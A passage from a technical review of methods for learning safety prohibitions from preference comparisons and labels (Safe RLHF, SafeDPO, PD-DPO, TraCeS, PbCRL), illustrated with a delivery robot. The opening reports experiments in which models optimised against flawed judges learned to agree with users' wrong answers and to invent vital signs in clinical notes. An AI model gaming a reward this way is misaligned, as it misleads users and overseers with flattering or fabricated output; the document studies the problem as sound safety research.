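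The team then tested this with language models, using numerical scores as feedback instead of comparisons. In one experiment, the user stated a wrong answer to a trivia question, and the model had to choose between that answer and the correct one. The original model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Optimising it against a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge on 256 answers drawn from the original model left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those answers were correct. When the team sampled more heavily from answers that the optimised model might give, 256 labels reduced the error rate to 2.1%.

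In the other experiment, a small model wrote clinical notes for a judge that rewarded thorough documentation and so overrated notes with invented vital signs. Only 1.6% of the untrained model's notes had three or more invented vital signs. The team used eight scored notes to revise the judge's instructions and then trained the model against the revised judge. When the eight notes came from the untrained model, the share rose to 19.8%. When they came from the better-targeted sample, it fell to 1.0%. Eight ordinary notes had only about a 12% chance of including even one with three or more invented signs, so this isn't surprising. (Another language model, not a physician, supplied the reference scores.)

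Both judges favoured the bad outputs, which is worse than failing to notice them. A reward model that has learned from the delivery robot's log to reward speed could easily favour the shortcut too.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) gives an example in which the data contained no violations. A simulated four-legged robot earned reward for following a circle, and crossing the boundary on either side was unsafe. An existing method, FISOR, learned from the safety costs recorded in this data. It couldn't distinguish states from which the robot could stay safe from states where a violation was already unavoidable, and the resulting policy left the region that the data covered and crossed the boundaries.

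Coverage is also central to theory about preference data. The error bound in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) depends on both the reward model's training error and a coverage coefficient. More comparisons of the same kind can reduce the training error, but improving coverage requires comparisons of behaviour closer to the new policy's.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on error for pairwise comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. If all n pairs come from the starting policy, then in the worst case the gap between the learned policy and the ideal one shrinks no faster than C/n, where C measures how much more some feature varies under the ideal policy than under the starting policy. For a feature that is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the variance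 is p(1 − p), where p is the violation rate. This is half the rate of mixed pairs, in which exactly one response is a violation.

This theorem is a poor fit for prohibitions. The hard cases in its proof have an ideal policy that often does things the starting policy rarely does, as when good answers are scarce, whereas a prohibition concerns things the ideal policy avoids. The theorem's assumptions also exclude an ideal policy that never violates, because the violation feature has no variance under that policy. The bound from Dandapanthula and colleagues fits prohibitions better, because their coverage factor includes the policy that results from a mistaken reward.

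### Finding the bad step

Even for a mixed pair, the judge gives only one answer about two whole runs. If the robot makes a decision every second, a ten-minute run has 600 steps, and perhaps 20 of them are in the play area. A reward model that adds up step scores can fit the judge's choice by lowering the score of any step in the losing run. Working out which steps led to the judge's choice is called credit assignment.

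Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated how many more runs a learner with a fixed dataset needs because of this vagueness. With H steps per run and one numerical outcome for each run, the learner needs on the order of H⁴/ε² runs to come within ε of the best policy. With a reward at every step, the corresponding lower bound is H³/ε². For the robot, the extra factor of H would be 600. Their guarantee for pairwise comparisons depends on H in the same way, apart from constants that describe the comparison model.

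That is fairly encouraging for comparisons, but the theorem assumes that every step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so one violating step can't reduce the total reward by more than one excellent step can add. The operator could scale down all the other rewards until a violation outweighed them. But then ε would have to shrink too, or the learner could ignore speed altogether and still count as nearly optimal.

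They also studied a goal that looks much more like a prohibition, in which a run counts as a success only if every step succeeds. The learner may then need a number of labelled runs that grows like 2^H, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, the bound implies that it may need more than 260,000 runs to get the expected shortfall in the success rate below one in eight.

Rare violations make the robot's problem much easier than the hard case, where almost every run fails and a failure therefore reveals almost nothing about which step was wrong. Almost every run in the robot's log succeeds, and if a step's safety depends only on what happens in that step, a safe label means that every step in the run was safe. Thousands of safe runs include the ordinary path, so the learner can rule it out as the cause of a violation. The remaining possible causes are whatever appears only in the violating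 runs, such as the turn off the path, the gate and the play area.

### TraCeS

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) uses this kind of elimination, but learns from safety labels instead of comparisons. Each label records whether a run has broken the rule by a given point, and the method assumes that later good behaviour can't undo a violation. The learner isn't given the cost function or the limit.

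The first part of TraCeS is a recurrent neural network, which reads a run one step at a time and keeps a summary of what has happened so far. At each step it outputs a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the predicted probability that the run is still clean. If four steps have factors of 0.99, 0.98, 0.05 and 0.99, the probability is about 0.05, and the third step accounts for nearly all of the drop. Training adjusts the factors until these products match the labels. Steps that are common in clean runs must keep factors close to 1, so the low factors end up on steps that mainly occur in violating runs.

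TraCeS then turns each factor into a cost by taking its negative logarithm. A factor of 0.99 gives a cost of about 0.01, and a factor of 0.05 gives a cost of about 3. The developer chooses d, the share of runs that should be acceptable, and an ordinary constrained learning algorithm keeps the average total cost per run below −ln d. By Jensen's inequality, if a policy meets this limit, the predicted probability that a run contains no violation is at least d on average. As the policy changes, TraCeS picks new runs for labelling, adds them to the old ones and retrains the network.

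Low and colleagues tried this on 12 simulated control tasks, in which a run became a violation once its total cost passed 25. Software labelled each run at intervals of 5 or 20 steps. With between about 2,600 and 8,800 labelled runs, TraCeS kept the average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks. A simpler method that estimated the cost and the limit separately did so on five. With only 1,000 labelled runs, TraCeS still succeeded on all 12 and the simpler method on two. On one task, though, the average cost was 22.1 with a standard deviation of 17.7 across training runs, so some of the resulting policies must have exceeded the limit.

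On some tasks, results were worse when the labels located violations less precisely. For a simulated two-legged walker with 1,000 labelled runs, labelling every 40 steps instead of every 20 raised the average cost from 22.6 to 29.6 and lowered the reward. With a single label at the end of each run, two of the four tasks tested went over the cost limit, even with 5,000 labelled runs instead of 1,000. One of them, a running robot called HalfCheetah, had an average cost of 50.8, compared with 21.3 with fewer runs but a label every 20 steps.

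*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) also spreads each run's single safety signal over the run's steps. In simulated highway driving, its learned costs rose gradually as the car approached other traffic. That makes sense as a measure of risk, but it can also penalize a driver who approaches a hazard and stops in time.

Low and colleagues also ran a small test with a human judge, who labelled whether the robot fell over in 100 HalfCheetah episodes for each of three training runs. In evaluation, the robot stayed upright in 67% of episodes with TraCeS, 50% with RLSF, a rival method that can use labels on short segments, and 33% with the simpler method. Even with TraCeS, the robot fell in a third of episodes, which is far from obeying the prohibition. Each method had only 30 evaluation episodes, so the lead over RLSF amounts to five episodes.

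TraCeS is good evidence that a learner can find the bad steps from coarse labels, but its tests provide little evidence about scarcity. None of them varied the violation rate. The target was usually d = 0.9, and the strictest was 0.99. The delivery robot's log already has 99.9% clean runs, so its present behaviour would meet even the strictest target. Labelling errors would also matter more when violations are rare. In the paper's tests, flipping 5% of labels raised the average cost for a simulated hopping robot from 18.0 to 33.9. At a violation rate of 1 in 1,000, judges who mislabelled 1% of runs would report about ten false violations for every real one.

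### Safer policies leave less to learn from

One response to poor coverage is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes. Kim and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε grows with ln(1/ε) when each batch comes from the latest policy, rather than 1/ε² when every batch comes from the starting policy. Each update brings the policy closer to the ideal, so the next batch contains more of the behaviour the learner needs to see.

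For prohibitions, this helps most when violations are frequent. Suppose a mistaken reward model teaches the robot to take the shortcut in half its runs. A fresh batch of 10,000 pairs then contains about 5,000 mixed ones, easily enough to correct the mistake, if the operator can tolerate the violations or has a good simulator. Once the correction brings the violation rate back to 1 in 1,000, the next batch contains about 20 mixed pairs. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a batch contains about 0.2, and getting 20 would take a million pairs. But at that same rate, a robot fleet that makes a million deliveries a year enters the play area about ten times a year.

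A learner that trains mainly on recent data can also forget what it learned earlier. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) described deep reinforcement learning agents that periodically repeated catastrophic mistakes because of such forgetting. In *Trial without Error* (2017), an agent learning from numerical rewards mastered the video game Pong, but its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept swinging between one in a billion and three in ten.

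*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes the same problem in a network that predicts safety from recorded violations. As the policy improves, unsafe examples become rarer, and the network can overfit to recent safe behaviour and forget earlier failures. To counter this, the method stores unsafe examples separately and includes a fixed share in every round of training.

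A separate store prevents forgetting, but it can't add kinds of violation that nobody has recorded. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to old preference data that resemble the new policy's behaviour. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks, but it can't supply comparisons that are missing from the data either. If the delivery robot learns to avoid both gates and then finds a gap in the hedge, the store will contain many examples of the gates but none of the hedge. Developers can create such examples deliberately. If they don't, the first evidence about the hedge will come when a robot goes through it into the play area.

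## Learning a separate cost function from preferences

The delivery robot's operator has been asking judges which of two runs was better, and their answers mix speed with safety. The operator could instead ask separately which run was more useful and which was more dangerous. The first set of answers would train a reward model, and the second a cost model, which scores how far a run breaks the safety requirement. The operator would then train the robot to find the policy with the highest reward among those whose cost stays within a limit.

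This helps with judges who deliberately choose violations. A judge who thinks that saving fifteen minutes outweighs a brief drive through an empty play area can now call the shortcut both more useful and more dangerous. Comparisons between runs without violations may also become more informative. If one run passes close to the open gate and the other keeps to the far side of the road, a judge asked which is better may pick the faster one, but a judge asked which is more dangerous will probably pick the one near the gate. With enough such answers, a cost model could learn that danger increases closer to the gate.

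But the second question doesn't make violations more common, and the answers still only rank runs, so they don't show where danger becomes forbidden.

### Two questions about every pair

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) applied this design to language models. Annotators first labelled each response individually as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 kinds of harm such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. They then compared responses to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. In one example, where the user asks how to become a serial killer, a complete, well-organised answer is preferred for helpfulness, while a refusal that mentions the legal risks is preferred for harmlessness.

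Asking separate questions made the annotators somewhat more consistent. They agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of harmlessness comparisons, against 61.65% when one question covered both. If every comparison had a right answer and annotators made independent mistakes, each would be wrong about 21% of the time on harmlessness and 26% of the time on the combined question. An error rate of 21% is still high for a safety rule. Some of the disagreement probably comes from pairs in which both responses are harmless and the choice is close to arbitrary.

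### How labels fix the zero point

The reward model uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The cost model C uses the same loss with harm in place of quality, plus two terms for the safety labels. For a pair in which annotators judged A more harmful than B, the loss is

$$L = -\ln\sigma\big(C(A)-C(B)\big) - \ln\sigma\big(s_A\,C(A)\big) - \ln\sigma\big(s_B\,C(B)\big)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}), and s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term pushes the more harmful response above the other. The label terms push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

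The safety labels set the zero point of the cost scale, which comparisons alone cannot do. Suppose A is unsafe with a cost of 2 and B is safe with a cost of −1. The loss is 0.05 for the comparison plus 0.13 for A's label and 0.31 for B's, or 0.49 in total. Adding 2 to both costs leaves the comparison term unchanged, because the difference is still 3. But B now has a cost of 1 despite its safe label, so the total loss rises to 1.38.

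Dai and colleagues show that the label terms also fit the Bradley–Terry model if each label is treated as a comparison with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Labelling a response unsafe counts as judging it more harmful than the boundary response, and labelling it safe counts as judging it less harmful. Nobody has to write the boundary response, because only its cost enters the formula.

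The comparisons seem to matter even when labels are available. When the team replaced the cost model with an ordinary safety classifier and used its raw output as the cost, training improved harmlessness much less. One plausible reason is that a comparison can show which of two unsafe responses is worse, while both responses get the same label.

Violations are still scarce when runs are labelled, since the robot's log would yield only ten unsafe labels. A cost model that couldn't distinguish a violation from the clean runs around it would give them all the same cost. At a violation rate of 1 in 1,000, the label terms alone would push that cost towards about −6.9, so the model would treat an unrecognised violation as very safe.

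### A penalty that adjusts itself

Dai and colleagues start by requiring every response to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero, which is close to a prohibition. They found this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, which lets very safe responses offset harmful ones.

Training then adjusts the policy to maximise R − λC, where R is the learned reward, C is the learned cost, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per unit of cost. Suppose a dangerous answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 4, and a refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −3. With λ = 0.5, the dangerous answer scores 3 and the refusal scores 0.5. With λ = 1, the dangerous answer scores 1 and the refusal scores 2. The refusal scores higher when λ is above about 0.86.

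After each training step, the method updates λ by the rule

$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\text{average cost} - \text{limit})$$

where α sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.01 and λ = 1, an average cost 2 units over the limit raises λ by about 2%, and an average 2 units under the limit lowers it by about 2%. Dai and colleagues set the limit at 0 in the first round of training and at −3 in the next two, which left a margin for error.

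### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

The team started from Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter instruction-following model, and ran the process three times. In each round they generated new responses, collected new labels and comparisons, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. From the second round, they also used red-teaming to find prompts that still produced harmful responses.

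On the evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo rating was also 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual chess scale, this means evaluators would prefer its responses to the original's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. Since helpfulness also improved, the method did not reduce harm simply by making the model refuse everything.

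These large improvements don't show how well the method works when violations are rare, because the starting model was unsafe about half the time. If each pair had contained two independent responses at that rate, about half the pairs would have been mixed, roughly 250 times the 0.2% share that the delivery robot's cost model had to learn from. The final rate of unsafe responses is also too high for a prohibition on nerve-agent instructions, although many of the evaluation prompts were chosen to provoke harmful answers.

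The cost model classified 95.62% of test responses correctly in the first round, but only 84.54% in the second and 85.88% in the third. The drop fits the idea that safer policies leave harder cases to learn from, but it may have other causes because the test data changed between rounds.

To test whether the adjustable penalty mattered, the team trained policies with seven fixed penalty weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 did better on both measures, but not as well as the adjustable penalty. GPT-4 judged these comparisons.

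This is decent evidence that adjusting the penalty is convenient, but weaker evidence that it is necessary. If training could reach any policy, the best policy under an average-cost limit would also be the best policy for some fixed λ, provided some policy stayed strictly under the limit. The advantage must therefore come from the gaps between the seven weights or from the way real networks train.

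### Constrained DPO

Safe RLHF is expensive, since it needs a reward model, a cost model and reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the reinforcement learning by using a fact about the ideal policy. If training multiplies a response's starting probability π₀(y) by e^{βr(y)}, up to a constant, then the reward can be read back from the trained policy π:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \text{constant}$$

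(Many papers write 1/β where this formula has β.) The constant is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two scores. DPO puts that difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy to fit the judges' choices.

With a safety requirement, the policy should optimize r − λc, but no judge has compared responses by that combined score. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) generates these comparisons. It trains reward and cost models as Safe RLHF does, computes r − λc for both responses in each existing pair, and uses these scores in the Bradley–Terry model to sample a new winner. DPO then trains the policy on the relabeled pairs. If the policy's average cost exceeds the limit, the method raises λ and repeats the process. Constrained DPO avoids reinforcement learning, but it needs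 the same helpfulness comparisons, harm comparisons and safety labels as Safe RLHF.

They tested it on Llama 2 with 2,000 prompts and five responses to each. Ordinary DPO had an average reward of 6.16 and an average cost of 12.45. Constrained DPO with λ = 0.4 had a reward of 4.26 and a cost of −0.58, just inside the limit of zero. The first-round Safe RLHF model was much safer, with a cost of −11.64, but its reward was only 0.39. It also started from Alpaca-7B rather than Llama 2, so the difference in results may not be due to the method alone. The costs of constrained DPO's responses had a spread of 16.70 around their average, so many individual responses were almost certainly over the limit.

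### SafeDPO

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) dispenses with the reward and cost models as well. It needs one comparison for each pair and a safety label for each response. According to *BSO* (2026), a later paper on safety training, SafeDPO changes the data before training by swapping any pair in which the judge preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, so that the safe response wins. It also adds a safety margin Δ, only for pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, which requires the policy to favour the safe response by more than ordinary DPO would.

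The swap handles judges who prefer violations. If a judge picks detailed nerve-agent instructions over a curt refusal, the labels override the choice. The target is also closer to a prohibition than an average-cost limit is. Kim and colleagues start from the hard constraint, which forbids every unsafe response, and convert it into an unconstrained objective whose ideal policy gives unsafe responses zero probability. *BSO* calls the margin a heuristic, while Kim and colleagues say that it preserves the theoretical optimum. Both can be right, because adding a finite margin to an infinite gap changes nothing in the ideal case but can affect real training.

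Their slides report safety close to 100% on a standard safety dataset, "at the cost of conservativeness". The method also worked on models with up to 13 billion parameters.

SafeDPO is especially vulnerable when violations are rare, because safety labels affect its training only through mixed pairs. With the robot's 10,000 random pairs, the labels would change at most about 20. The rest would train the policy exactly as ordinary DPO does, so most of the training would still be about speed even if every label were correct.

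### What the primal-dual theory adds

The methods described so far came with little theory about how much data they need. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide some in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, which expands on work they first posted in 2025. Their method is "primal-dual", meaning that it alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ, as Safe RLHF does.

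Their first algorithm, PD-DPO, trains two policies and no separate reward or cost model. Ordinary DPO on helpfulness comparisons produces the first policy, whose probabilities reveal the reward. The second policy should follow r − λc, so its probabilities, together with the first policy's, reveal the cost. For any two responses A and B,

$$c(A)-c(B) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[r(A)-r(B) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right)\right]$$

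Training adjusts the second policy until these cost differences predict the harm comparisons. Suppose A is 3 points more helpful than B, and judges call A more harmful 88% of the time, which implies a cost difference of 2. With λ = 2, A's combined score should be 1 point lower than B's (3 − 2 × 2 = −1). With β = 1, training should cut the odds of A against B to about 37% of their starting value.

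Adjusting λ requires the average cost itself, which can't be calculated from cost differences. PD-DPO therefore uses binary safety labels too. It assumes that the probability of an unsafe label is σ(c), so a response that people label unsafe 88% of the time has a cost of 2. If they always label it unsafe, the estimated cost would be infinite, so the algorithm caps it at an assumed maximum. In the language-model experiments, Wei and colleagues used 1,024 labelled examples to adjust λ.

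Their theorem bounds how far the learned policy can exceed the cost limit. Parts of the bound shrink in proportion to 1/√K, 1/√N and 1/√M, where K is the number of rounds, N the number of labelled responses and M the number of repeated labels for each. The rest depends on how well the comparisons cover the responses that the ideal and learned policies produce. A response that nobody has compared contributes its maximum to the bound, however many other comparisons there are. A learned policy that produces such responses can therefore still make the bound large.

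The bound also deteriorates quickly when violations are serious. The terms for learning costs from comparisons contain the factor

$$e^{2C_{\max}} + e^{-2C_{\max}} + 2$$

where C_max is the largest possible cost. It is 9.5 when C_max is 1 and about 22,000 when C_max is 5. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, keeping those terms equally small would take about five million times as many comparisons. This is a worst-case calculation, but the cause is familiar: when judges almost always agree, their answers reveal little about how large a cost is. The theory also treats every prompt and response as a separate entry in a table, so it can't give a realistic number for a chatbot.

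Another version of PD-DPO collects new comparisons as it trains and adds a bonus for responses that judges have rarely compared, so it doesn't depend on the original data's coverage. In a simulation with 30 prompts and 10 responses to each, it found good permitted responses that the fixed-data version missed. For a prohibition, though, rarely compared responses include violations, so the operator would need somewhere safe to try them.

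### A limit that uses only comparisons

A second algorithm from the same work, PD-IPO, uses neither safety labels nor the Bradley–Terry model. It defines a response's cost as the probability that judges call it more harmful than a random response from the starting model. Comparisons alone are enough to estimate this probability, and the developer sets a limit κ on its average.

This is a constraint, but the limit is relative to the starting model. Suppose that model has a violation rate of 1 in 1,000, and judges choose at random between two clean responses but always recognise a violation when only one response contains one. A policy that never violates would then average 0.4995 and the starting model 0.5, so κ would have to lie between the two to forbid violations. With a million independent comparisons, the standard error of the average would be 0.0005, as large as the difference. If judges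 preferred some clean responses to others, a policy could also offset its violations by producing more of the clean responses they consider least harmful.

The penalty for a violation is also limited, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and the penalties for two responses therefore can't differ by more than λ. *Suan* (2026), another paper on safety training, describes a similar limit as an advantage of the method that PD-IPO builds on, because it prevents unbounded score gaps and overfitting. Such a limit is sensible for ordinary preferences but less attractive for a rule that no gain should outweigh.

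Both algorithms did well in tests on two larger models. The safety score is the average cost with its sign reversed, so higher scores are better in both columns.

| Method | Llama 3 safety | Llama 3 helpfulness | Qwen 2.5 safety | Qwen 2.5 helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.9 | −5.3 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| SafeDPO | 13.0 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| PD-DPO, λ = 1 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
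| PD-DPO, λ = 3 | 13.6 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| PD-IPO, λ = 0.75 | 16.1 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 3.2 |

With λ = 3, PD-DPO was about as safe as SafeDPO and more helpful. PD-IPO was clearly the safest on both models. But the scores are averages rather than violation rates, and they come from Safe RLHF's own reward and cost models, so they would not reflect any violation that those models fail to detect.

### Adding the penalty after training

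A developer may not want to retrain a model each time the safety requirement changes. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and apply the penalty when it produces a response. In the simplest version, Best-of-N, the model writes N responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc.

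The method, LARA, chooses λ once, using a small set of prompts. It samples several responses to each from the unchanged model and uses them to estimate the average cost at different values of λ. Raising λ never increases the ideal policy's average cost, so a simple search can find the smallest λ that meets the limit. LARA requires existing reward and cost models, which Chittepu and colleagues trained on helpfulness and harm comparisons with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Without labels to anchor it, the zero on such a cost scale is arbitrary, so the developer would have to choose the limit another way, such as by inspecting responses with different costs.

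They prove that the estimate of λ approaches the right value as the numbers of prompts and responses grow, but the bound is very loose. If the largest reward, the largest cost, the largest λ considered, and β all equal 1, the bound requires about 240 million responses per prompt to reduce just one of the three error terms to 0.1, though LARA needs far fewer in practice.

In tests on two three-billion-parameter models, the chosen λ kept the average cost within the limit, and smaller values didn't. For Llama, learned reward and cost models rated Best-of-N with λ = 0.6 as more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. Safe RLHF still had the best overall balance. But when GPT-4o-mini rated the same responses, Best-of-N's ratings barely changed with λ. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini's tendency not to separate helpfulness from harmlessness. Its ratings of the two had a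 correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. They may be right, but the result could also mean that LARA improves the score from a learned cost model more than it reduces harm.

If the unchanged model's sampled responses include no violations, their average cost may already be within the limit when λ = 0, in which case LARA applies no safety penalty. Best-of-N can't return a refusal if the model didn't sample one. If a model complies with 99% of requests for nerve-agent instructions, 16 samples include a refusal only about 15% of the time.

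### Grouped preferences with margins

Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, infer the constraint from comparisons. They assume the learner already knows the task reward and has a list of features that might matter, such as the distance to the target or whether the robot is in a certain region. The learner has to find which features carry a penalty and how large each penalty is.

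An expert sorts runs into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. Every run in a better group then counts as preferred to every run in a worse one. With 60 runs in each of three groups, this produces 10,800 comparisons without anyone having to compare runs in pairs.

The expert also says roughly how the gaps between groups compare, for example that the gap between bad and very bad is four times the gap between good and bad. To use this information, the method subtracts a margin m from the preferred run's score in the Bradley–Terry formula:

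$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B)-m)}}$$

Here r is the average score per step. Without a margin, a gap of 3 gives a probability of 0.95. With m = 2.9, the same gap gives only 0.52, and the learner has to widen it to 5.9 to reach 0.95. The method tries several sets of margins and keeps the one that best reproduces the expert's ratios. The size of the penalty therefore comes from both the comparisons and the expert's extra information.

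At each step, the learner makes a small random change, either switching one feature's penalty on or off or changing its size. It keeps the change if the expert's preferences become more probable. Otherwise, it keeps the change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old one. It then returns the most probable combination of penalties. Because the method is Bayesian, it can also show which other combinations remain plausible.

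Papadimitriou and Brown tested it in four simulations. The first was a navigation task with penalties of 10 and 100 for entering two regions. Even without margins, the method identified both regions as the constraints, while a simpler Bayesian method wrongly penalized other features as well. Adding the expert's four-to-one ratio brought the penalties closer to their true sizes. The second simulation used a robot arm with penalties of 20 and 100.

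In the other two tests, simulated running robots received a penalty for going past an invisible line, and the learner had to find it. Its typical error was about 0.3 for a line at position 8 and 0.4 for a line at position 10. A method that learned only from demonstrations was off by about 8 and 10, which put the line near the robots' starting point. The new method was also six to seven times faster, because it doesn't have to train a new policy for every guess. But it had more information, because its data identified which runs were bad.

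In those two tests, the good group contained the safe runs and the bad group the violating ones. The method used only the ranking of the groups, but a person who sorts runs this way is in effect labeling each one safe or unsafe. Half the runs contained violations, and the runs came from trained policies rather than people.

Sorting the delivery robot's logged runs would yield far more comparisons than pairing them at random. Ten violating runs and 9,990 clean ones make 99,900 mixed pairs, and watching each run once would take about 1,700 hours instead of the 3,300 needed to judge 10,000 pairs. But every mixed pair includes one of the same ten violating runs, so the comparisons can't distinguish "at the north gate" from "in the play area" if every violation used that gate. The list of features matters even more, because the robot can't learn the rule in the form "in the play area" unless that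 feature is on the list, and an operator who includes it has already written down most of the rule.

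## When missing a violation costs more than a false alarm

A system with a learned prohibition can miss a violation, such as driving through a gap in the play area's hedge, or raise a false alarm over allowed behaviour, such as using a lane that runs past the hedge. A miss could injure a child, while a false alarm delays a parcel, so the operator should accept many false alarms to avoid one miss.

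### The cost-ratio threshold

Let p be the probability that a behaviour is a violation, given everything the operator knows. Allowing it has an expected cost of p × c_missed, and forbidding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_false. Forbidding is therefore the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}} + c_{\text{missed}}}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If a miss is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1001, or about 0.1%.

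One in 1,000 of the delivery robot's logged runs entered the play area, so a run about which the operator knows nothing else has a p of 0.001, just above the threshold. The operator should therefore forbid every run except those that the evidence shows to be safer than average. There is plenty of such evidence for the main path, which has thousands of clean runs, but little for unusual routes.

The usual cost model weights a missed violation and a false alarm equally. In Safe RLHF, the safety labels push a response's cost towards the log-odds that people would call it unsafe, so the boundary at zero corresponds to a probability of one half. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the boundary should be at about −6.9. The developer can move it there, or leave it at zero and multiply the loss on every unsafe label by 1,000, but neither change adds any information about violations.

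An operator who is unsure which actions are violations has to choose some ratio, even though a ratio of 1,000 may seem to turn the prohibition back into a finite penalty rather than a rule that no gain outweighs. An infinite ratio would forbid every action that has any chance of being a violation, and in practice every action has some chance.

### Estimating a one-in-a-thousand chance

Suppose the robot could use a new lane behind the play area, and the operator wants to be 95% confident that the chance of a violation is below the threshold. If both mistakes were equally bad, five clean runs would be enough. At a threshold of 1/1001, it takes about 3,000. The number of clean runs the operator needs before allowing anything new grows in proportion to how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

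The decision rule needs only a best estimate of p, but with so little data the estimate depends mostly on what the operator assumed beforehand. An operator who starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely needs 999 clean runs to bring the estimate down to the threshold. An operator who starts with a guess of 1 in 1,000, and gives it as much weight as 1,000 earlier runs, needs only one clean run.

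Even the robot's overall violation rate is uncertain at this level. Ten violations in 10,000 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%, which includes the threshold. Labelling errors add to the uncertainty. If people mislabel 1% of clean runs, the operator has to distinguish a perfectly safe lane, where 1% of runs are labelled unsafe, from a lane at the threshold, where about 1.1% are.

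An operator who can't estimate the cost ratio can limit one kind of error instead. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* describes the Neyman–Pearson approach, which detects as many cases as possible while keeping the false-alarm rate below a chosen level. For a prohibition, it would be more natural to cap the miss rate and then minimise false alarms. But measuring the miss rate requires recorded violations. Even if a detector caught all ten violations in the robot's log, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

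### PbCRL

Safety costs are often heavy-tailed, meaning that a few runs cost far more than the rest. For example, a robot that hits one obstacle is likely to incur more costs soon afterwards. Li and colleagues argue that standard Bradley–Terry training tends to produce a symmetric cost distribution instead, which underestimates the average cost. A policy can then meet the learned limit while exceeding the real one.

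Their method, PbCRL, starts from the Safe RLHF loss, which uses both comparisons and safety labels, and changes the term for a run that people labelled unsafe:

$$-\ln\sigma(C) \quad\text{becomes}\quad -\ln\sigma(C-\delta)$$

The margin δ creates a "dead zone" just above the boundary. With δ = 1, an unsafe run with a cost of 1 has a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.31 without the margin, so training pushes its cost up harder. A further term encourages the cost model to give different runs different costs, so that the policy gets a clearer signal.

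During policy training, the method collects labels on new runs. It then adjusts the margin δ to bring the share of runs that the cost model places above zero closer to the share labeled unsafe.

The team tested PbCRL on six simulated robot tasks. Software generated the comparisons and labels from the true costs. Each method had 20,000 queries, and PbCRL used 18,000 of them before policy training began. The table shows results for the three navigation tasks. Return is the total task reward. The oracle learned from the true costs.

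| Task (cost limit) | Standard model: return | Standard model: cost | PbCRL: return | PbCRL: cost | Oracle: return | Oracle: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 24.26 | 26.97 | 23.41 | 18.50 | 23.50 | 20.70 |
| Push (35) | 4.09 | 41.85 | 3.20 | 34.86 | 4.77 | 36.17 |
| Button (40) | 9.01 | 50.78 | 8.73 | 37.51 | 8.96 | 38.25 |

The standard model also went over the limit on two of the three locomotion tasks, while PbCRL's average cost stayed within it on all six tasks. PbCRL earned less reward than the standard model on every task, including about 4% less on Goal and 22% less on Push.

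The margin, δ, needed tuning. Setting it to 0 gave returns of 24.55 on Goal and 4.15 on Push, but the cost model still underestimated costs, as the standard model did. A margin of 0.1 helped only slightly, and a margin of 2 made the policy too cautious. When the team trained the cost model only on the initial data, without fresh labels, PbCRL exceeded the cost limits on both tasks, with an average cost of 22.70 on Goal and 37.48 on Push.

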